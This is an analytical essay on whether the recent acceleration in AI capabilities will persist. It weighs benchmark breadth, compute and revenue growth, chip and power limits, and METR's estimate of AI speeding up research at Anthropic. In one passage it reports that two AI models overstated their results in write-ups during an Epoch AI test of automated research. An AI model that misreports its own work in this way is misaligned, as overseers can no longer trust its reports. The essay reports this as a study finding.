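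Models have also improved at using a computer as an office worker would. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Physical work is much further behind. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues.

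Outside programming and mathematics, almost none of these results give a rate of progress for both before and after 2024. It is therefore unknown whether progress in writing, robotics and research judgement has sped up since then. The recent speedup may be limited to some of the tasks these models can do.

### What breadth can do for the rate of progress

Breadth may prolong a speedup by giving developers more tasks to work on. Image classifiers had little left to do once they had nearly exhausted the ImageNet labelling task. A general model has no final task of this kind, so when it saturates school mathematics, its developers can train it on competition problems, then on research problems, or on law and accounting. Rein argues that if the techniques that improved programming are general, applying them to other work may mostly take ordinary commercial effort.

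How far this goes depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark results would look nearly the same in both worlds.

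In the contingent world, moving to new tasks at a steady pace can sustain the rate of progress but doesn't increase it. Suppose that training for a new kind of task adds 7 points a year to an index for two years, then adds nothing. A developer who starts on one new kind every year always has two in progress and gains 14 points a year. To gain more, the developer has to start on more than one new kind each year. Once no worthwhile new kinds are left, the gain falls to 7 points the next year and then to zero.

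If progress holds at 14 points a year, it is faster than before but no longer accelerating. Gains across many benchmarks are therefore a reason to doubt that the recent speedup was a brief jump, but not a reason to expect compounding, unless progress in one field makes progress in the next easier. Programming could have that effect if models use it to improve AI research, but this AI feedback could occur even if models were good at very little else.

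Some transfer between fields is likely, and the deep world would have a great deal of it. But an ability that all fields share can also stall in all of them at once. Suppose each of ten skills has a one-in-five chance of stalling next year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten stall is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same training method and stall only when it does, the chance is one in five. People who cite breadth as protection against settling are implicitly assuming independence, but the high correlations between skills that make these models look general are evidence against it.

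The two usual arguments from breadth are in tension. The more closely abilities are tied together, the less work it takes to spread an improvement across them, but the more vulnerable progress is to a single failure or common limit.

There is little evidence about which world is closer to ours. Epoch AI reads Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in how scores differed from what their single number predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

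Such differences persisted in 2026 but were modest. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, three points is under three months of progress. A developer's choice of focus seems to make a small difference, but all the leading developers invest heavily in both subjects, so this comparison can't show what would happen to a subject they neglected. WeirdML comes closer to showing that, and progress on it has not sped up, which fits the contingent world better.

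Krakauer also found that, on four older benchmarks, a single factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. He interprets this as growing specialisation. But the later group has only four models, as he acknowledges, and one of the benchmarks, GSM8K, was nearly saturated by then. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations fall even if models have not specialised.

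The two main stages of training may differ in how broadly they improve a model's skills. Ruan and colleagues found a strong general factor in models straight from pretraining, where predicting all kinds of text improves all kinds of skill. Reinforcement learning rewards success at particular tasks, so its gains may spread less. If that is right, the gains since 2024 came more from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's improved pretraining in 2026 should eventually raise scores on neglected tests such as WeirdML as well. A speedup on those tests would be good evidence for this explanation, but I know of no such speedup so far.

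### Deep learning was already broad

The contrast between narrow speedups in 2012–2016 and a broad one now also depends on treating the earlier speedups as separate events. They could equally be treated as one event, because the five fields shared methods and hardware, and their fast periods overlap a good deal.

| Year | Fields in their fast period |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Speech |
| 2012–2014 | Speech, images |
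| 2015 | Speech, images, Atari, Go |
| 2016–2017 | Speech, translation, Atari, Go |
| 2018 | Translation, Atari |
| 2019 | None |

If anyone had published a composite index of these fields, it would have shown a speedup that spread from one field to four in four years. An observer in 2016 could reasonably have argued that progress from a method with so many uses was unlikely to slow soon. By 2019, all five fast periods were over. On this view, breadth does not set the recent speedup apart, because the earlier one was also broad. It was arguably broader than the speedup researchers have so far demonstrated in general models, which is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

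Deep learning was a broad method in 2012–2016, but the systems trained with it were narrow, and the method took about five years to spread from speech recognition to translation. Today an improvement made in pretraining reaches every use of the model on the day of its release. This difference mainly affects how quickly gains spread, but it may also affect how they end. The early fields slowed at different times between 2015 and 2018, partly because each had its own limits. Fields that all rely on one model are more likely to slow together, so the recent speedup could end more abruptly than the earlier one.

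A less discouraging explanation for the table's empty last row is that the list omits the field where deep learning went next. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and language models became the main line of progress. If the period since 2012 is a single episode, breadth sustained it by opening new fields while progress in the old ones settled. For general models, progress on today's benchmarks would then settle much as it did on ImageNet, and the next speedup would appear in some kind of work that those benchmarks barely measure.

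## Investment and computing power

Developers spend vastly more on general models than anyone spent on AlexNet or AlphaGo, but the computing power used in training has grown no faster than it did then. A steady rate of progress depends much more on that growth than on the size of the budget, so today's budgets are a weaker reason to dismiss the 2012–2016 precedent than they seem. They are also already so large that they can't keep multiplying for long. The more important difference is that general models now bring in enough revenue to pay for much of their own expansion.

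### What the systems took to build

Krizhevsky and his two colleagues trained AlexNet in five to six days on two video-game graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. DeepMind used 50 graphics processors for about four weeks to train the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and the paper describing it had 20 authors. The version that beat Lee Sedol a few months later used 48 of Google's own AI chips just to play.

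Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public.) Many of them are not researchers, so the comparison with a list of authors is loose. Anthropic's spending on computing is easier to interpret. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). OpenAI had even more computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a common unit.

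Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Less than 13 years later, training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many. Epoch AI lists this as the largest known training run. Newer models have probably used more, but their developers rarely publish figures.

### Why growth matters more than size

Ruan and colleagues found that the general ability of models in one family rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Each multiplication of compute by the same factor therefore adds the same amount to the score:

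yearly gain = k × log₁₀(g)

Here g is the factor by which compute grows each year, and k is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. The formula does not include a developer's starting compute. If k is 20, a developer whose compute grows fivefold every year gains 14 points a year, whether it starts with two graphics cards or a million data-centre chips. A developer whose compute only doubles each year gains 6 points a year. One that spends billions every year on training runs of the same size gains nothing from compute and has to rely on better methods.

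A larger budget can help a company find those methods, because it can pay for more researchers and experiments. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that once this research computing is counted, AI itself accounts for less than half of the company's speedup. But if good ideas get harder to find, a constant research budget will yield fewer of them over time, so research spending also has to keep growing to maintain the pace.

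*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute grew roughly in line with improvements in computer chips until about 2010, and much faster after that. From late 2015, large companies began to train models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, and compute for these very large models grew more slowly. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) covered only the largest training runs and found much faster growth.

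| Models | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 2010 | Sevilla and colleagues | 20 months | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | 6 months | 4× |
| Very large models from late 2015 | Sevilla and colleagues | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Largest runs, 2012 to 2017 | Amodei and Hernandez | 3.4 months | 12× |
| Since 2010 | Epoch AI | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Leading language models since 2020 | Epoch AI | 5.2 months | 5× |

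The last rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It is close to the fourfold yearly growth that Sevilla and colleagues found for the 2010s, and less than half the rate that Amodei and Hernandez found for the largest training runs. Recent progress has therefore not benefited from unusually fast growth in compute.

The trend in OpenAI's estimate did not continue at the same pace. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold. It had plenty of room to grow because researchers started with only two graphics cards. They moved to dozens of processors, then to hundreds, then to chips designed for neural networks, and could make each of those moves only once. Had the trend continued at the same pace after AlphaGo Zero, a model released in mid-2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

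Lack of compute also doesn't explain very well why the early speedups ended. AlphaGo Zero was the largest run in OpenAI's series, and it appeared in the year when gains in Go fell by about two-thirds. Image recognition slowed in 2016 and 2017 while the largest AI training runs were still growing rapidly, although those runs were mostly in other fields. On Bartha's test, bigger budgets undermine the precedent only if the early speedups ended for lack of money. The strongest example of that is Go, where DeepMind stopped funding further work because it had other priorities.

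### Whether compute caused the speedup of 2024

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, doubling the yearly gain through compute alone requires squaring the yearly growth factor of compute. Compute that had been growing fivefold a year would have had to start growing 25-fold a year in 2024.

Nobody has found anything like that. Epoch AI fits a single trend to the training compute of leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. For 2022–2024 alone, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. That is too wide to reveal a moderate change, though even the upper end is well below 25-fold. Most of 2022–2024 also came before the speedup, and Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' training runs after early 2025.

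OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about fourfold each year because chips improved too. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's grew about threefold a year. These increases are enormous, but the growth rates are close to the earlier pace.

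Worldwide, growth in new computing capacity slowed just before models began improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Installing chips and training models on them each take months, so the 2023 surge may have given models a delayed boost in 2024. That would explain a one-time jump better than faster improvement that was still continuing in 2026.

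The speedup probably came from how developers used their compute. Before 2024, compute grew fivefold a year and ECI scores rose by 6 to 8 points a year. Since then, compute has grown at about the same rate, but scores have risen by 14 points a year.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-off catch-up

Because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, developers could at first expand it much faster than their total budgets. That growth falls sharply once the share is large. For example, if total training compute grows fivefold every year and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% and stays there, growth in reinforcement learning compute slows to fivefold a year once the share stops rising.

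| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50× |
| 2 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 25× |
| 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 5× |

In year 3, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so its growth falls from 25-fold to fivefold. Even a developer that gave up pretraining entirely could double reinforcement learning's share only once more. The slowdown comes from the budget limit rather than a problem with the method, which receives more compute than ever.

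Real developers seem to have moved through these stages quickly. OpenAI said o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, whose full version was released in December 2024. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If other companies were at a similar stage, most of the possible gain from giving reinforcement learning a larger share of compute had been used up by the end of 2025.

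On this account, the recent speedup is a jump spread over about two years. The jump would still be large. If the time horizon doubles every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, it ends up about ten times as long as it would have been. After that, AI systems would improve at the old rate but stay two years ahead of the old trend.

Reinforcement learning may have contributed less than this suggests. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. He had thought a time horizon of eight hours was possible by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. He estimated that progress on METR's tasks in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. If a manyfold increase in reinforcement learning sped up progress by only about half,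 the end of that increase should not slow progress by much more than that.

The forecast that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027 rests on this account. It had not come true by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A full return to the old doubling time of seven months at the start of 2026 therefore looks unlikely, but a partial slowdown is harder to rule out. A one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about 50 hours by November 2026 if it had kept doubling every three and a half months, but to only about 18 if the doubling time had returned to seven months in January 2026. METR's best figure for a public model, 27 hours, is between the two. This check is rough because the result depends heavily on the starting figure, so METR's fitted trend deserves more weight.

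Developers may have avoided the slowdown by expanding something else. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, possibly because the company was catching up on work it had put off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations that April, also seemed ahead of trend on programming tasks. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have increased training compute unusually sharply. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. An increase like that brings progress forward, and a company can't repeat it every few months.

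One catch-up may thus have followed another. The one-off account could be right about reinforcement learning and still give the wrong date for the slowdown, because nobody knows how many other neglected parts of the process developers can expand. There can't be much left to gain from dividing computing power differently. More than half of Anthropic's already goes to research and development, so shifting the rest there would less than double the amount for research and development and leave none to serve customers.

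### Revenue as a source of further growth

When a company improves a general model, customers pay more for it, and the company can spend the money on developing the next one. Work on Go and Atari in 2012–2016 did not bring in money this way. A better Go program, for example, earned DeepMind almost nothing. Speech recognition and translation, however, already had commercial uses.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so that customers moving from one to the other don't count as growth. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. In 2026 their annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by late August. Revenue was growing about as fast as spending on compute, or faster.

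The balance between revenue and computing costs can change quickly, as it did at Anthropic. At the end of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in more than two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

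Growth then slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that revenue grew to about two and a half times its first-quarter level in the second quarter, but rose only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Computing costs rose to nearly $10 billion, so revenue per dollar of computing fell to about $1.70. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and believes growth has probably picked up again.

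Even in the slow quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to support the trend in compute. Growth of 45% a quarter is 4.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the company's spending on compute has grown. But the company would have to sustain that rate from a much higher base. Its annualized revenue would have to rise from $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to about $300 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and $1.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2028, which is far more than any company takes in today.

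Anthropic has already committed to some of this growth. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, about $441 billion, which equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These contracts make the computing power more likely to arrive even if sales fall short for a while, but they also make a long shortfall more dangerous for the company and its lenders.

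### Limits in chips, power and money

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on growth. Prices in 2026 support this view, as companies with money were evidently short of chips. Todd notes that the cost of renting computing power, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by about 30% in four months. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

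The leading developers have so far increased their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as total supply.

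The total supply of computing power is growing more slowly than leading developers' training runs. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates imply that supply grows about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent rise in chip sales. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold annual growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That starting amount is almost 1% of world output. Doubling it every year would bring it to about 8% of today's output in 2030 and about 32% in 2032.

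A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, also takes about two years to build. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site would then be growing a little more than twofold a year. Developers can increase training compute faster than that by spreading a training run over several sites or running it for longer. But the length of leading training runs has already grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, a limit it expects developers to reach around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need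 to add chips faster to keep up that growth.

Epoch AI (2026) also presents a more optimistic view in its review of 2025, which describes a study of possible bottlenecks to scaling until 2030. The study found that each could probably be overcome, though Google DeepMind, which commissioned it, has an interest in the answer. The two views are compatible, since it may be physically possible to build the data centres but hard to find customers who will pay for them.

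Slower growth in compute would not stop progress. If growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the formula above, with k still at 20, would give a yearly gain of 8 points, about the same as before 2024, instead of 14. If the extra benefit from reinforcement learning ran out as well, the gain would be about 4. Better methods could make up some of the difference.

In Epoch AI's illustration, the leading companies would run short of room to grow between about 2028 and 2030. A speedup that began in September 2024 and ended then would have lasted four to six years, longer than most of the early speedups but about as long as the one in speech recognition. Epoch AI believes spending could keep multiplying beyond that only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

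## AI's contribution to AI research

Improving a model takes chips and money, but also the work of designing experiments, writing code and interpreting the results. AI systems now do a good deal of this work. They were probably making a real contribution to research at Anthropic by late 2026, though outsiders can't tell how large it was, and even a large contribution might lead only to faster but steady progress.

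### Feedback before AI could do research

Deep learning's early successes also helped later research, mostly by attracting people and money, though the networks themselves did none of the research work. Google hired AlexNet's three makers in 2013 by buying their small company, and it bought DeepMind the next year. Free software libraries, such as Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, spared researchers from programming every network from scratch.

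Between 2012 and 2016, automated network design came closest to AI doing AI research. In late 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a network to propose designs for other networks. Their system tested 12,800 designs on a small image-recognition task, using 800 graphics processors, and the best design was about as good as the best human ones. The system replaced only a little human thought, because it chose among options the researchers had laid out, and it needed a lot of computing, because it had to train every candidate.

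AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so as it got stronger, it had better games to learn from. Even with this feedback loop, its rating rose steeply for a few days and then much more slowly for weeks. Progress can therefore slow even when a program helps to improve itself, if each further improvement is hard enough to find.

On Bartha's test, AI feedback is a critical disanalogy only if a shortage of research labour helped to end the early speedups. Go fits that description, because DeepMind moved on to other problems, and with almost unlimited research labour it could have continued with Go as well. Image recognition fits it badly, because the gains shrank even as the contest attracted more and more entries, so extra labour alone didn't keep progress going.

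### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of AI feedback comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people full time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for the work free of charge. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

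METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate also varies with how METR does the analysis, from 1.1, which is hardly a speedup, to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

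METR guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and if it has risen only to 1.4, about 0.3 of the 0.4. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

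Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. METR saw the redacted material, but it did not settle the matter. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

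METR also disclosed some reasons for caution. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could also lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, believes that the company has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's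 models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July. METR reached its estimate independently, which matters because Anthropic is about to sell shares and has something to gain from a reputation for fast progress. The result also surprised people who study the subject. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

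### One speedup at each company

Anthropic's speedup could have happened without any AI feedback. nostalgebraist argues that when the best ECI score began to rise faster in 2024, only OpenAI's models had sped up. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Epoch AI's public scores are enough to show this, without Anthropic's internal data. OpenAI set most of the records after its speedup, and Anthropic took over after its own.

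The rate of improvement has doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic. If AI feedback had arrived on top of the 2024 speedup, the best score should now be rising about four times as fast as it did originally, and it is not. Nobody attributes OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Both could come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, if Anthropic expanded it later than OpenAI did.

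This explains well how Anthropic's speedup began, and it fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but it explains the following year less well. A company that is only catching up should slow down once reinforcement learning takes a large share of its compute, yet METR found that the faster pace was continuing in October 2026. METR has reasons for thinking that AI sustained the pace, but Anthropic redacted them.

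OpenAI's models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so its progress is a test of the two explanations. If AI feedback nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should also be having a second speedup. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 could be that speedup, unless gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog.

OpenAI's internal records give less support to the feedback explanation. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI has grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. The researchers may be waiting for chips, running larger experiments, or generating a lot of code that doesn't lead to an experiment. Larger experiments could still mean faster progress, so the nearly flat count doesn't rule out a speedup, but it is a reason not to assume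 that researchers are getting ten times as much done.

Part of Anthropic's gain may also have been a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, and found that this matched the data quite well. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. If so, the rate was still rising, but the error bars are wide enough that dprkay doesn't rule out noise. Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it, and one considers it the biggest factor.

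### Labour and experiment compute

AI research needs labour to think up and program experiments, and computing power to run them. Tadepalli combines the two with a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Software progress means better methods, which let a developer train a better model with the same compute. Its speed depends on two inputs, each measured as a multiple of its old trend, so when both equal 1, progress continues at its old pace. The exponents on the inputs add up to 1, so doubling both doubles the speed, while doubling only one increases it by less.

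| Labour | Experiment compute | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Labour in this formula means working speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) defines a fourfold gain as AI help worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would usually achieve less, because they would get in each other's way. Greenblatt thought at the time that Anthropic was very unlikely to be getting a fourfold gain.

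Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has more experiments worth running, and so has a strong incentive to give those researchers more computing power. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company also quadruples their experiment compute, software progress goes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Applying the same split to the 80% of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI's labour and 36% for extra experiment compute, with the other 20% unexplained. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, since a company can run more experiments without enlarging its final training runs any faster.

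Tadepalli's argument is weakest where he infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic's total spending on computing roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, close to its average annual growth since 2023. Only growth above the old trend can explain a faster pace, so these totals don't support him much. Anthropic may have moved computing power from customers to research, but it hasn't published figures that would show this.

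He also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, describes his test of this assumption. If chips get more expensive as a company buys more, it will buy fewer, and more of the credit will belong to AI's labour. But AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

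The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with both gains. But the split matters a great deal for a forecast. A company can run more copies of a capable AI system only if it has the chips, and it needs still more chips for the experiments those copies propose. If nearly half the acceleration came from experiment compute, limits on chips and money would also restrain how much AI can speed up AI research.

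Cotra assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend, and so infers a much larger gain in labour. In her calculation, overall progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half, and training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If methods normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

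Cotra then treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, which makes both exponents 0.5. Doubling the speed of software progress through labour alone therefore takes a fourfold gain, and tripling it takes a ninefold gain. The gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace, so she estimates that it may need to be about tenfold after several months. She calls this figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

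Much of the gap between Cotra and Tadepalli comes from experiment compute. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, a labour gain of two to three times would have been enough at the start, instead of four to nine. Suppose AI triples researchers' effective speed, and methods normally supply half of all progress. Overall progress would then be 1.4 times as fast if experiment compute stayed on its old trend, and twice as fast if it tripled too. METR's estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 are therefore both consistent with a threefold gain in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

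### How much AI helps researchers

AI could make researchers ten times as fast only if it sped up the work that takes up at least 90% of their time. If it did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the researcher would be only five times as fast. Tests of AI systems suggest that AI still can't speed up some of the hardest parts of research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. They ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both overstated their results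 in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully match it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

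Neither test shows how well an ordinary researcher would have done. Published methods are the ones that succeeded, and most human attempts to match one might also fall far short. The two tests also cover only three research problems. But their results are consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important work by itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) discusses records from inside OpenAI and Google that also show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply.

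AI could still speed up research a lot by taking over the engineering. In a pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The comparison is with an older model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But a script's running time is easy to measure, and AI does best on tasks with easily measured results.

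People outside Anthropic report gains from AI well below tenfold. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI tools had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Their median estimate for speed was three times, but METR warns that speed tends to overstate value because people spend some of the time they save on less important work. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

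Counts of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An AI system may write longer code for the same job, and people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand.

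This evidence fits a gain of a few times better than a tenfold one. The argument for a tenfold gain is that easier engineering may partly replace good judgement, because a researcher who can try ten ideas at once has less need to know beforehand which one will work. But trying all ten takes ten times as many experiments, which again requires more compute.

### When feedback compounds and when it settles

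In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes AI feedback as a loop. Better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how large an improvement one pass through the loop produces, relative to the improvement that started it.

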